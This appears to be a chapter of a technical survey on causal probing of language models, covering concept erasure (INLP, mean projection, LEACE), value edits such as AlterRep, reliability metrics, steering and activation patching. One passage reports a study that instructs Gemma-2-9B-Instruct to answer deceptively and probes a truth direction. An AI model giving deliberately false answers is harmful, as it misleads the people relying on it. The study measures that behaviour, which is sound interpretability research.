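Accuracy reached only 59.51% with fine-grained part-of-speech tags restored, compared with 66.49% for coarse tags. Restoring the fine tags should have helped more, because they give more information about a missing word. INLP must therefore have removed other useful information along with the fine-grained tags.

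### More directions than dimensions

The evidence is weakest for dependency labels. BERT's accuracy was 4.67% after either INLP or random removal, and the divergence from its original predictions was 7.77 in both cases, so the comparison provides no evidence about whether BERT uses dependency labels.

The table also lists 820 removed directions, although the hidden state has only 768 dimensions. Elazar and colleagues calculated the figures in the table by multiplying the number of rounds by the number of labels, in this case 20 and 41. If the directions overlap, this count is higher than the number of dimensions removed. For example, some of a probe's rows can be weighted combinations of others, and then the rows span fewer dimensions than their number.

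Random directions almost never overlap in this way, so 820 of them span the whole space, and the projection turns every hidden state into the zero vector. The output layer then gives the same scores at every position, so the model always predicts the same token. On this account, 4.67% is how often that token is correct. In a reproduction, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) removed 900 random directions as the control for fine-grained part of speech and got the same accuracy of 4.67% and divergence of 7.77.

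Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that INLP removed all the information from the masked hidden states in the dependency experiment. The 20.46% accuracy after they restored the labels therefore measures how well one can guess a word from its dependency label alone.

INLP directions can overlap, so removing the same number of random directions can erase more of the hidden state. In the reproduction, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues counted 738 INLP directions for dependency labels in masked BERT, but removing them reduced the number of independent dimensions in the hidden states by only 425. Removing 738 random directions should eliminate almost exactly 738. Random removal also changed the states more, leaving an average cosine similarity to the originals of 0.19, compared with 0.50 after INLP (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction). For coarse part of speech, removing 240 counted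 directions eliminated 210 dimensions, so the comparison with random removal is much fairer.

This helps explain why the reproduction disagreed with the original about fine-grained part of speech when the word was visible. Accuracy after INLP was similar in both studies, at 12.31% in the original and 14.6% in the reproduction. But accuracy after random removal was 56.47% in the original and only 4.86% in the reproduction, where it was lower than after INLP. INLP removed 585 directions in the original before stopping and 765 in the reproduction, so removing the same number at random left 183 dimensions in the original but only three in the reproduction.

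Dobrzeniecka and colleagues therefore did not reproduce the original finding for fine-grained part of speech with INLP, but they found an effect with newer methods that remove far fewer directions. They reproduced the result for coarse part of speech. For dependency labels, random removal did slightly more damage than INLP, and both left accuracy below 10%. They could not repeat the experiments on named entities and phrase boundaries because the data were unavailable.

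The comparison between INLP and random removal is more informative before they wipe out the hidden state. Elazar and colleagues also measured accuracy after every round of INLP in masked BERT and report that it fell much more steeply than after random removal. This suggests that BERT's predictions depend on the directions found in the early rounds. It is weaker evidence about the property as a whole, since the early rounds remove only part of it.

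### Damage to different kinds of words

A single accuracy score also conceals which predictions depend on the property. Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from masked hidden states and measured accuracy separately for each kind of word. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Word to predict | Before removal | After random removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 78.01 | 72.94 | 4.28 |
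| Particle | 96.40 | 95.71 | 18.74 |
| Determiner | 82.29 | 83.53 | 16.64 |
| Pronoun | 70.29 | 61.93 | 33.23 |
| Verb | 46.72 | 44.85 | 34.99 |
| Noun | 42.91 | 38.94 | 34.26 |
| Numeral | 40.32 | 40.19 | 33.41 |

The largest losses were for function words, which belong to small, nearly fixed classes. English has only a handful of determiners, such as "the" and "a", but thousands of nouns, so information about part of speech narrows the candidates for a missing determiner far more than for a missing noun.

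After the removal, BERT often replaced function words with content words. In the sentences that Elazar and colleagues inspected, "and" became "rotate", "of" became "say", and "a" became "final". They also ran a part-of-speech tagger on BERT's predictions for 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks. It tagged 200 as nouns or verbs before the removal and 3,982 afterwards. One would expect these errors if the model had lost information about part of speech, so the result is more convincing than a drop in average accuracy alone. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also found that predictions of function words worsened most when the target word was visible.

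In another experiment, Elazar and colleagues took one part of speech at a time and used 60 rounds of INLP to remove only the distinction between it and all the others. Removing the distinction for determiners lowered overall accuracy from 56.98% to 51.04%. Doing the same for nouns lowered it only to 55.79%, just below the range for random removal (56.05% to 56.49%). Some distinctions therefore matter much more than others, so it is too broad to say that BERT "uses part of speech".

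### Erasing a property in earlier layers

These experiments altered only the hidden states after the last layer. To find out where BERT uses each property, Elazar and colleagues also removed it after an earlier layer and ran the remaining layers on the altered states. They did this for the four properties that INLP could remove without eliminating too many dimensions.

They first checked whether later layers could recover the property. When the word was visible, BERT was good at recovering coarse part of speech after they removed it from any of the first seven layers. New probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points lower than usual, compared with 17 to 46 points lower after removal from the upper layers. The trend was the opposite for masked words. After removal from layer 2, probes on later layers reached only 32.7% to 42.1% accuracy, compared with 31.76% from always guessing the most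 common tag.

They then measured how each removal affected word prediction, compared with a random removal from the same layer. For masked words, coarse part of speech mattered most around layer 3 and again at layer 12, although probes could decode it accurately only towards the end of the network. Named entities mattered most at layer 4, phrase ends at layer 6, and phrase starts at layers 5 and 7. This supports the suggestion that BERT uses phrase boundaries before the last layer, though removing phrase starts had only a small effect.

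For visible words, removing coarse part of speech lowered performance most at layer 11, by 40.99 points. Removing named entities also lowered it most there, by 31.09 points. Elazar and colleagues contrast this with the pipeline claim by Tenney and colleagues, which places part of speech in the early layers. In both studies, the later layers matter for named entities, but the results conflict on part of speech. The studies used BERT models of different sizes, but this is unlikely to explain the conflict because Tenney and colleagues found the same general order in both sizes.

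The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Tenney and colleagues measured where a probe can extract a property, whereas erasure measures how much the final prediction depends on the property being present at one layer. BERT could compute part of speech in its first layers, as the pipeline claim suggests, but erasing it there might still do little damage because later layers can recover it from other information, such as the word's identity. After an erasure at layer 11, only one layer remains to recover the property.

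Elazar and colleagues interpret their results as showing which layers are responsible for processing a property. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. Removing part-of-speech information at layer 11 does serious damage, so that information matters there, but an earlier layer may have computed it.

Tracking how a property moves through the network requires a more specific task. Lasri and colleagues used the same kind of erasure to study grammatical number, and measured only whether BERT chose the right verb form. A model needs the subject's number to do this reliably, whereas it can often predict a word without knowing where a phrase begins. They found that number information moves from the subject to the verb between layers 3 and 8, mostly through other words in the sentence.

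### What linear erasure leaves behind

INLP removes only what a linear probe can find. After Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to remove gender from word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but an MLP with one hidden layer still identified gender with 85.0% accuracy. In their talk, Elazar and colleagues explain that linear removal suits BERT's last hidden state because the model only multiplies it by a matrix afterwards. Earlier hidden states still pass through nonlinear MLP blocks, which could use the information that INLP leaves behind.

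The argument has a gap even after the last layer, because BERT compares the scores of thousands of words. Suppose a hidden state is one number, h, which is 0 for nouns and either −1 or 1 for verbs. No threshold separates nouns from verbs. But a model with a three-word vocabulary could give the words the scores −h − 0.5, 0 and h − 0.5. The first word scores highest when h is −1, the second when h is 0 and the third when h is 1. If the first and third words are verbs and the second is a noun, the model always chooses a word of the right class. A property that a linear probe cannot detect can therefore still affect which word gets the highest score.

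Elazar and colleagues add that probes can rely on any feature that correlates with the labels. They saw signs of this in the layer experiments, where probes on later layers sometimes scored higher after a removal than before it. It is also unclear whether BERT represents a property such as part of speech separately, so that it could be removed without disturbing anything else. They therefore describe what INLP removes as only an approximation of the property and urge caution about causal interpretations. They do not rank the properties by importance, because INLP removed a different share of the hidden state for each one.

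The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents amnesic probing as a test of whether information is causally relevant to a model's behaviour. It lists two assumptions, that the property is decodable and that an effective procedure exists for removing only that property. Checking that a new probe fails after the removal tests whether linear information about the property is gone, but not whether everything else is intact.

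Results that show no effect need the same caution. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) applied INLP to models that judge how two sentences are logically related, and removed the correct answer from their representations. Performance barely changed, although a model has to represent its answer in some form to give it. The paper suggests that this happened because the probes' directions make up a tiny part of a very large representation. Removing phrase starts from BERT involved only 36 of 768 dimensions, so its lack of effect could have a similar cause. The 2023 paper therefore proposes the reverse experiment, called mnestic probing, in which the researcher keeps only the directions that the probes found and measures how well the model still performs.

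## How cleanly a property can be erased or changed

To show whether a model uses a property, an erasure experiment must remove that property and little else. INLP, the repeated projection that Elazar and colleagues applied to BERT, uses linear probes to find the directions to remove, but the probes can pick the wrong ones. Some later methods find the directions without a probe, and others change the property's value instead of erasing it.

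### Why an accurate probe can find the wrong direction

In the earlier example of early nouns and late verbs, the probe mixed part of speech with position because the two always varied together in its training data. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can mix two features even when the intended one is enough for perfect accuracy. Their proof concerns max-margin probes, which INLP often uses. These probes place the boundary between classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

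Suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state encodes a person's profession and the second their gender. People of one gender have the states (1, 1) and (−1, 3), and people of the other have (−1, −1) and (1, −3). The second coordinate alone separates the genders perfectly, with the nearest states 1 unit from the boundary. The diagonal direction (1, 1) also separates them perfectly, but the nearest states are 1.41 units from its boundary. A max-margin probe therefore learns the diagonal direction, which mixes gender with profession.

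Projecting out the diagonal moves (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to (0, 0), which erases those people's professions. It moves (−1, 3) to (−2, 2) and (1, −3) to (2, −2), where the second coordinate still reveals gender. A new person at (1, 3) would move to (−1, 1), which represents the opposite profession. Another round of INLP would reduce every state to zero.

A classifier that predicted profession from the first coordinate would now make mistakes, although it never used gender. As Kumar and colleagues point out, the drop in accuracy would count in amnesic probing as evidence that the classifier used gender. Elazar and colleagues check for this kind of damage by restoring the gender labels, but this would not always expose the error. A retrained classifier could combine the labels with the remaining information to recover everyone's profession after the first round, but not after the second.

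On an artificial task and three text datasets, INLP removed more of the features needed for the main task when that task was more strongly correlated with the erased property. Eventually the classifier was guessing at random. The proof assumes that the two features occupy separate coordinates and agree in the examples nearest the boundary. It shows that INLP can fail under favourable conditions, but not how often it fails in a model such as BERT.

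### Erasing the difference between averages

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, proposed mean projection, which needs no probe. For a property with two values, it averages the hidden states for each value and projects out the direction from one average to the other. This requires only one direction, whereas INLP may need many rounds. For a property with more values, mean projection uses one direction per value, from the average of all the other states to the average for that value.

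In the example above, the averages for the two genders are (0, 2) and (0, −2). Mean projection therefore removes only the second coordinate and leaves everyone's profession intact.

*LEACE* (2023) explains why equal averages are enough to defeat a linear probe. The probe's output is W h + b, so its average output for a class depends only on the average hidden state in that class. For cross-entropy and other convex losses, the average loss within a class is at least as high as the loss on the average output. If every class has the same average state, no linear probe can therefore have a lower loss than a constant guess. The converse also holds, so the exact condition for preventing linear prediction is

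average of h among states with label j = average of h among all states, for every label j

This is equivalent to zero covariance between every coordinate of h and every label.

Many transformations meet this condition, including mean projection. The method called LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the linear transformation, with a constant shift, that does so while moving the hidden states as little as possible in average squared distance:

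h′ = h − W⁺ P W (h − average h)

Here W rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in all directions, P keeps only the directions that correlate with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. In the example, LEACE moves two people, one of each gender, to (1, −1) and the other two to (−1, 1), which erases gender but preserves profession. The average squared distance moved is 4, compared with 5 for mean projection.

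A linear score can rank examples from two groups better than chance even when the group averages are equal, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes. Suppose the scores along some direction are −1, −1, −1 and 3 for four singular subjects and 0 for each of four plural ones. Both averages are 0, so a linear probe trained with cross-entropy learns nothing, but a threshold at −0.5 sorts seven of the eight correctly. As with INLP, a model's nonlinear layers could use such differences.

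These methods also cannot separate properties that are correlated. The early nouns and late verbs have different averages along the diagonal, so mean projection and LEACE would both erase position along with part of speech. A newer method, SPLINCE, protects information about the main task by preserving the covariance between the hidden states and the task's labels. *LEACE* also proposes concept scrubbing, which applies the erasure at every layer in turn. This addresses a problem in Elazar and colleagues' experiments, where later layers could recover a property after it was removed from an earlier one.

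### Comparing the three erasers on BERT

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues reproduced the amnesic experiment and also tested mean projection and LEACE. The table gives BERT's accuracy on visible words, which was 94.12% before any removal. The control removed the same number of directions, chosen at random.

| Property | Method | Directions removed | After removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
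| Dependency label | INLP | 779 | 8.74 | 4.67 |
| Dependency label | Mean projection | 41 | 79.49 | 93.98 |
| Dependency label | LEACE | 41 | 86.82 | 93.71 |
| Fine part of speech | INLP | 765 | 14.60 | 4.86 |
| Fine part of speech | Mean projection | 45 | 65.39 | 93.85 |
| Fine part of speech | LEACE | 45 | 70.96 | 94.01 |
| Coarse part of speech | INLP | 240 | 72.95 | 90.21 |
| Coarse part of speech | Mean projection | 12 | 86.87 | 94.05 |
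| Coarse part of speech | LEACE | 12 | 90.18 | 93.95 |

Removing random directions did more damage than INLP for two of the three properties, but less than mean projection and LEACE for all three. This control is easier for the newer methods to pass, however, because removing 41 random directions out of 768 hardly affects BERT. Doing more damage than random removal shows that the removed directions matter, but not that they encode only the target property.

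In the other control, which restored the dependency labels, accuracy recovered almost fully after mean projection (96.75%) and LEACE (96.58%), but reached only 87.06% after INLP. The labels could therefore replace most of the information that the two newer methods removed. Both methods also erased the property almost completely. After either one, a new linear probe identified dependency labels with 14.33% accuracy, compared with 11.44% from always guessing the most common label.

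The three methods give very different estimates of how much BERT depends on a property. Removing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy by 21 points with INLP, 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. INLP's figure probably includes damage to other information, and the other two may be too low if nonlinear traces of the property survived. The experiment is good evidence that BERT uses coarse part of speech here, but not of how much.

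The methods are more consistent in which words they reduce accuracy on. Mean projection and LEACE each lowered accuracy on determiners from 88% to 21% but left accuracy on verbs unchanged.

### Changing a value instead of erasing it

Changing a value, as Hao and Linzen did when they reversed the subject's number, lets a researcher predict a specific change in the output. In an early test, *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) trained probes to read the subject's number from an LSTM's hidden states, then adjusted those states in the direction that would make the probe's answer correct. The LSTM then chose the right verb more often, which suggests that the probe had found information the network used.

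Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) turned INLP into a method for changing values, called AlterRep. It removes the part of the hidden state along each of INLP's directions, then adds a component that puts the state on the chosen side of the probe's boundary. For one direction w of length 1, moving a state to the negative side gives

h′ = h − (w · h) w − α |w · h| w

where α sets the strength of the edit. In the earlier two-unit example, erasing number moved a singular subject from (3, −1) to (2, −2), which is not the state of any real subject. AlterRep with α = 1 moves it to (1, −3), which is exactly the state of a plural subject. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues changed whether BERT's hidden states marked a word as part of a relative clause, and the effect on BERT's choice of verb was consistent with English grammar.

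Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, used gradients instead of fixed directions to adjust a hidden state repeatedly until a syntactic probe gave the answer they wanted. They then ran the rest of the model on the adjusted state. The probe can be nonlinear, so the method can also change properties that have no linear encoding. The results suggested that some BERT-based models use a representation similar to the tree distances that Hewitt and Manning's structural probe recovers.

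Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) made perhaps the most convincing edit of this kind in *Emergent World Representations*. They trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from lists of Othello moves, without giving it the board or the rules. They then trained nonlinear probes to identify what was on each square, and used gradients to change the colour of a piece in the model's hidden states. The model's predicted moves shifted to those legal on the edited board, even when no legal game could have produced that board.

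Changing one piece can make some moves legal and others illegal elsewhere on the board, and the probes' training labels contained no information about legal moves. An edit that merely disrupted the model would be very unlikely to produce the right set of legal moves. The result is strong evidence that Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board to choose moves. It does not show how the model works out the board from the moves, or how it applies the rules.

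### Completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared methods for erasing and changing a property in BERT. They used sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb must agree with "boy". The aim was to erase or reverse the subject's number at the masked verb without affecting the number of "keys", the noun just before the verb.

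To check the results, they trained separate probes on sentences in which the two numbers were independent, so that a probe for one could not rely on the other. Completeness measures how fully an intervention transforms its target. For a change of value, it is the probability that the checking probe assigns to the new value. For an erasure, the ideal is an even split between singular and plural. If p is the probability of singular, then

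completeness = 1 − 2 · |p − 0.5|

Intervention selectivity measures how little the probabilities for the other noun's number change, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is unrelated to the probe selectivity that Hewitt and Liang measured. The two scores combine into

reliability = 2 · completeness · selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

These are the results for BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

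| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | changes value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | changes value, gradient-based | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | changes value, gradient-based | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | changes value, gradient-based | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | erases, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | erases, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

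The gradient-based methods changed the subject's number fairly thoroughly but often disturbed the other noun. INLP and RLACE, which searches for the smallest set of directions to remove, disturbed the other noun less but left much of the subject's number in place. A completeness of 0.33 means that the checking probe typically still gave either singular or plural a probability of about 0.83. AlterRep used the same probes as INLP but was much more reliable, and it had the largest effect on behaviour. BERT originally chose the right verb 98.62% of the time, and at most settings AlterRep reduced this almost to zero.

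Gradient-based edits were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode number less linearly in its earlier layers. No method was reliable in every layer, and the erasers were the least reliable in nearly all of them.

Canby and colleagues argue that erasure scores badly because no real sentence has a subject without a number. The probes used to check the erasure were never trained on such states, so their predictions may be confident even if the information is gone. Part of the gap in reliability between erasing a property and changing its value could therefore come from the measure. The experiments also covered only one other property and did not test mean projection or LEACE. They still answer one objection to causal probing as a whole, because the criticisms by Kumar and colleagues concern erasure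 and do not automatically apply to changing a property's value.

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) edits the hidden state without using a probe to guide the edit. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues instead change the hidden state in the direction that most increases the score of the target word relative to the original, such as "are" relative to "is". On the same agreement data and a second benchmark, they report higher reliability than earlier methods in Pythia-70M and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The method is useful for controlling a model, but its results are weak evidence about how the model uses grammatical number. At the last layer, the edit raises the score of "are" by construction, whether or not the model chose "is" because of the subject.

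### Accurate probes with little influence

A direction that works well for decoding a property may work poorly for changing it. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) tested both uses in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, on hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. For the prompt "Paris is part of", they subtracted the direction for France from the hidden states of "Paris" at every layer and added the direction for Germany. They counted the edit as a success if "Germany" became more probable than "France".

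In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the correct parent category 75% of the time on average, and edits succeeded 56% of the time. Random edits of the same size succeeded only 0.14% of the time, so the direction clearly mattered. But this test of success is lenient, because the intended parent was the most probable of all the answer choices in only 31.1% of cases after the edit, up from 1.0% before. The gap between decoding accuracy and edit success was wider in Qwen3 14B, where decoding accuracy for organisms was 80% but only 12% of edits succeeded.

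One cause may be the way researchers fit their probes. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, analysed probes that predict a number, such as a birth year, by minimising squared error. If one describes the hidden states using uncorrelated directions, the weight that a probe gives to each direction is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance along the direction + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. An unregularised probe has λ = 0. Suppose one direction has a variance of 4 and a covariance with the target of 1, while another has a variance of 0.0001 and a chance covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.25 and 10, so the probe mostly follows a direction that barely varies. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights become 0.24 and 0.01.

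Emneby and colleagues tested this in Llama-2-7B with prompts that ended in "was born in 19". From the model's hidden state for a person born in one decade, they took the component along a probe's direction and inserted it into the hidden state for a person born in another decade. This should have made the model predict the first person's decade. They compared the probes' directions with one they had trained on the outcomes of such swaps.

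| Direction | Decoding error | Error in the predicted decade after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Unregularised probe | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Regularised probe | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Trained on swaps | 0.69 | 6.4 |

Swapping along the direction that was best for decoding didn't help, since the error was 13.7 with or without the swap. Testing the probes on new people would have revealed the problem here, because the unregularised probe's decoding error rose to 0.38, while the regularised probe's was 0.28. But in a toy transformer, the unregularised probe was still better at decoding new examples, even though swaps along its direction had almost no effect.

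Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty that gave the best swaps, so some of the regularised probe's success comes from selection. But they chose from only about a dozen directions, all fitted only for decoding. The mathematics applies to probes that predict continuous quantities, while most probes predict categories.

When a probe's direction affects behaviour, its largest components may not be responsible. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and removing the probe's direction from the model's hidden states flipped 18.1% of its answers. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the direction into latents and removed 16 latents at a time, choosing them in different ways.

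| Latents removed | Answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|
| Most aligned with the probe's direction | 6.1 |
| Most influential on the answer, judged by gradients | 5.4 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1 |
| Largest contribution to the probe's score, including how active they are | 17.6 |
| Random | 0.8 |

The latents most aligned with the probe's direction changed the probe's score more than three times as much as those high on both rankings, but flipped half as many answers. Alignment ignores how active a latent is, and when Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account, the probe was a good guide to which latents mattered. Their evidence therefore counts against judging latents by the probe's weights alone, but not against using the probe.

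In a test on 800 statements, removing the latents high on both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", so these latents seem to push the model towards answering "True". Removing them did not make the model honest, and its accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%.

### When the same edit works and when it fails

The effect of an edit also depends on the text. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, defined a concept by a set of words that express it and calculated how a small edit changes their total probability. They split the change into three factors:

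change in probability ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

- Capacity is how much the edit changes the scores of possible next words relative to each other.
- Responsiveness is how easily the concept's probability can change in this context. If its words have a total probability of q, responsiveness is √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5 when q is 0.5 but only about 0.03 when q is 0.001.
- Alignment is the correlation between the edit's effect on each word's score and whether that word expresses the concept. It is negative if the edit favours the wrong words.

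One of their examples is the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". They added a direction for green at different positions and measured the effect on the probability of "green" as the next word. Capacity was more than three times as high at the final position as at earlier ones, but alignment was 0.14 there and 0.88 at the earlier word "green". The edit had 3.2 times as large an effect at "green" as at the final position.

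Across four models and 50 concepts, Shafran and Geva compared cases in the top and bottom quarters for capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Low capacity reduced the effect of an edit by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could make the concept less probable. The best direction for promoting a concept also varied with context. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2.

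Training probes using only directions with high capacity lowered median decoding accuracy from 93.8% to 90.4% but improved a combined score for steering and fluency by 17% to 118%, depending on the model. So ordinary probes use some directions that help with decoding but have little effect on the output. The formula is an approximation for small edits, and it measures a concept only through the words that express it.

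### A preregistered test during training

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tracked decoding and control during training in six sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from different stages of training. Xun fixed the analysis and decision rules in advance. At eight stages of training, probes decoded the answers to four kinds of task almost perfectly. But adding the probe's direction to the hidden state had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training stage.

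In the other five combinations, the edit helped once and made the answer worse four times. Chance alone would produce about two such results in 48 tests. Xun concludes that information becomes readable before it affects behaviour, but the study found almost no stage at which the probe's direction affected behaviour. The two main preregistered hypotheses, about how the timing changes with model size and training, both had indeterminate results.

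The study treats any effect below its noise level as unresolved. The largest effect in any combination was 0.016, which is below the noise levels of 0.029 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model and 0.033 for the 12-billion-parameter model, so the results for these two models cannot distinguish a small effect from none. The study also lacks a comparison with an untrained network, because its earliest models had already trained for 1,000 steps.

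Preregistration makes it less likely that Xun chose the analysis to fit the results, but it cannot make up for low precision or a poor choice of direction. Xun tested only additions along the probe's own direction at one location. Emneby and colleagues found that a different probe, fitted to the same hidden states, can succeed where the most accurate one fails.

### What an edit's effect can establish

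If an edit has no effect, the researcher can conclude only that this change, at this location and strength, did not noticeably alter the measured output. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* shows why concluding more is risky. It used sentence pairs in which one noun phrase replaces another, such as "I ate an apple" and "I ate a fruit". By design, whether the first sentence implies the second depends only on how the two phrases are related and whether the context reverses the direction of the inference, as "not" does.

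Using INLP to erase both of the features that determine the answer changed one model's accuracy from 79.79% to 80.11%. Erasing the answer itself also had little effect on that model, but it lowered another model's accuracy by 16.53 points. These models contain a nonlinear step between the edited state and the answer, so they may have used information that a linear eraser leaves behind. The first result therefore doesn't show that the model ignored the two features.

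A null result is stronger evidence that the model does not use a property if a separate probe confirms that the edit was complete and the same method succeeds on a property the model is known to use. Without these checks, the null result might instead occur because the model uses another encoding of the property or because the context leaves little room for change.

If an edit changes the output, then the output depends on something in the edited directions, at least in the contexts tested. To attribute the change to the property itself, researchers also need evidence that random edits of the same size have less effect and that the edit leaves related properties mostly intact. The evidence is even stronger if the output changes in a specific way they predicted, as with the legal moves in Othello.

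Even a specific effect may not reflect how the model normally works. Emneby and colleagues cite a warning that edits can push activations to values that never occur naturally and so activate pathways the model does not otherwise use. They reduced this risk by inserting only values the model had produced for a real person.

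## Evidence from restoring hidden states

In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies an internal state from one run into the other, and measures how the output changes. Unlike erasing or editing a property, this doesn't require the researcher to choose a property and find its directions first. Repeating the swap for every layer and token shows where the difference between the inputs affects the answer. The swaps that Yao and colleagues used to score components for verb agreement are one form of activation patching.

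### Direct and indirect effects

The method comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) explains this analysis with the example of a drug that causes headaches. Some patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects their illness. The drug therefore has a direct effect on the illness and an indirect effect through aspirin, which is the mediator. In a language model, a change to the input corresponds to the drug, and a neuron or attention head can be the mediator.

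Vig and colleagues studied gender bias with prompts such as "The nurse said that". They measured y, the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she", and then replaced "nurse" with "man". Let y(input, z) be this ratio when the mediator has the value z, and let z_nurse and z_man be the mediator's values in the two ordinary runs. Then

total effect = y(man, z_man) / y(nurse, z_nurse) − 1

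direct effect = y(man, z_nurse) / y(nurse, z_nurse) − 1

indirect effect = y(nurse, z_man) / y(nurse, z_nurse) − 1

To measure the indirect effect, researchers keep "nurse" in the input but give one component the value it would have had for "man". In Vig and colleagues' example, "he" had a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "nurse", a ratio of 0.14. After "man", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1, so the total effect was about 93. Researchers can run the same sentence through a model under every condition, whereas a doctor cannot observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

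Direct and indirect effects do not have to add up to the total effect. Suppose the output is 1 if the mediator and the rest of the model both have their new values, and 0 otherwise. The total effect is 1, but the direct and indirect effects are both 0, because each is measured by changing only one of the two. A component can therefore be essential even if its indirect effect is 0. For effects measured as differences instead of ratios, *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) proves that the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. In this example, the direct effect of the reverse change is −1, so the total effect is 0 − (−1) = 1.

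### Heads and neurons for gender bias

Vig and colleagues studied attention heads using prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". They compared the continuation "was screaming", which fits the farmer, with "was caring", which fits the stereotype of a nurse. They then changed "she" to "he" and transferred the heads' attention weights from one run to the other.

In GPT-2 small, transferring the weights of 10 heads had as large an effect as transferring all 144. The first six heads the search selected were in layers 4 and 5. Of the three heads with the largest effects, one attended from the pronoun to the stereotypical person, another to the words after that person, and the third to the other person. But many of the remaining heads reduced the effect, so the 10 heads may match the full set partly because the search left those heads out.

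The neuron experiment used 2,873 short prompts about professions and changed activations only at the profession word. Changing about 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of changing them all, and 57% of these were in the word embeddings or the first layer. This is weak evidence about where the model processes gender, because giving "nurse" the embedding of "man" is the same as changing the word.

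The neurons also interacted strongly. In GPT-2 small, the indirect effects of single neurons added up to only 4.0, while changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. For the heads, the sum of the separate effects was within about 11% of the joint effect in every GPT-2 model tested. Testing components one at a time therefore gave a good estimate of the heads' joint effect in this task but missed most of the neurons' joint effect.

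### Causal tracing in three runs

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied mediation analysis to factual recall and called their procedure causal tracing. One of their prompts is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". The procedure takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researcher stores every hidden state.
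2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings. The rest of the prompt stays intact, but the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, the researcher adds the noise again but replaces the hidden state at one token and one layer with its clean value. All later computation continues from there.

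If P is the probability of the correct answer in each run, then

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

The probabilities in this example are invented:

| Run | Probability of "Seattle" | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.60 | – |
| Corrupted | 0.10 | total: 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 |
| Restored at "Needle", layer 15 | 0.40 | indirect: 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 |
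| Restored at "in", layer 15 | 0.11 | indirect: 0.11 − 0.10 = 0.01 |

Restoring the clean state at "Needle" recovers 60% of the lost probability, and restoring the one at "in" recovers almost none. Such percentages can add up to more than 100% across states. The state at layer 16 contains most of what was in the state at layer 15, so restoring either one may recover the same information. If layers 14, 15 and 16 each had an indirect effect of 0.30, their sum would be 0.90, which is more than the total effect.

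### Results on 1,000 facts

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers, completes correctly. They repeated each corrupted run with ten samples of noise. The correct answer's probability averaged 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.47% in the corrupted ones, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

Restoring a single state had a large effect at the last token of the prompt in the final layers, as expected, and also at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. At the subject token, the average indirect effect peaked at 8.7 percentage points in layer 15, nearly half the total effect. However, the paper's appendix gives an average probability of 15.0% after restoration there, an increase of only about 6.5 points, so the size of the peak is not entirely clear.

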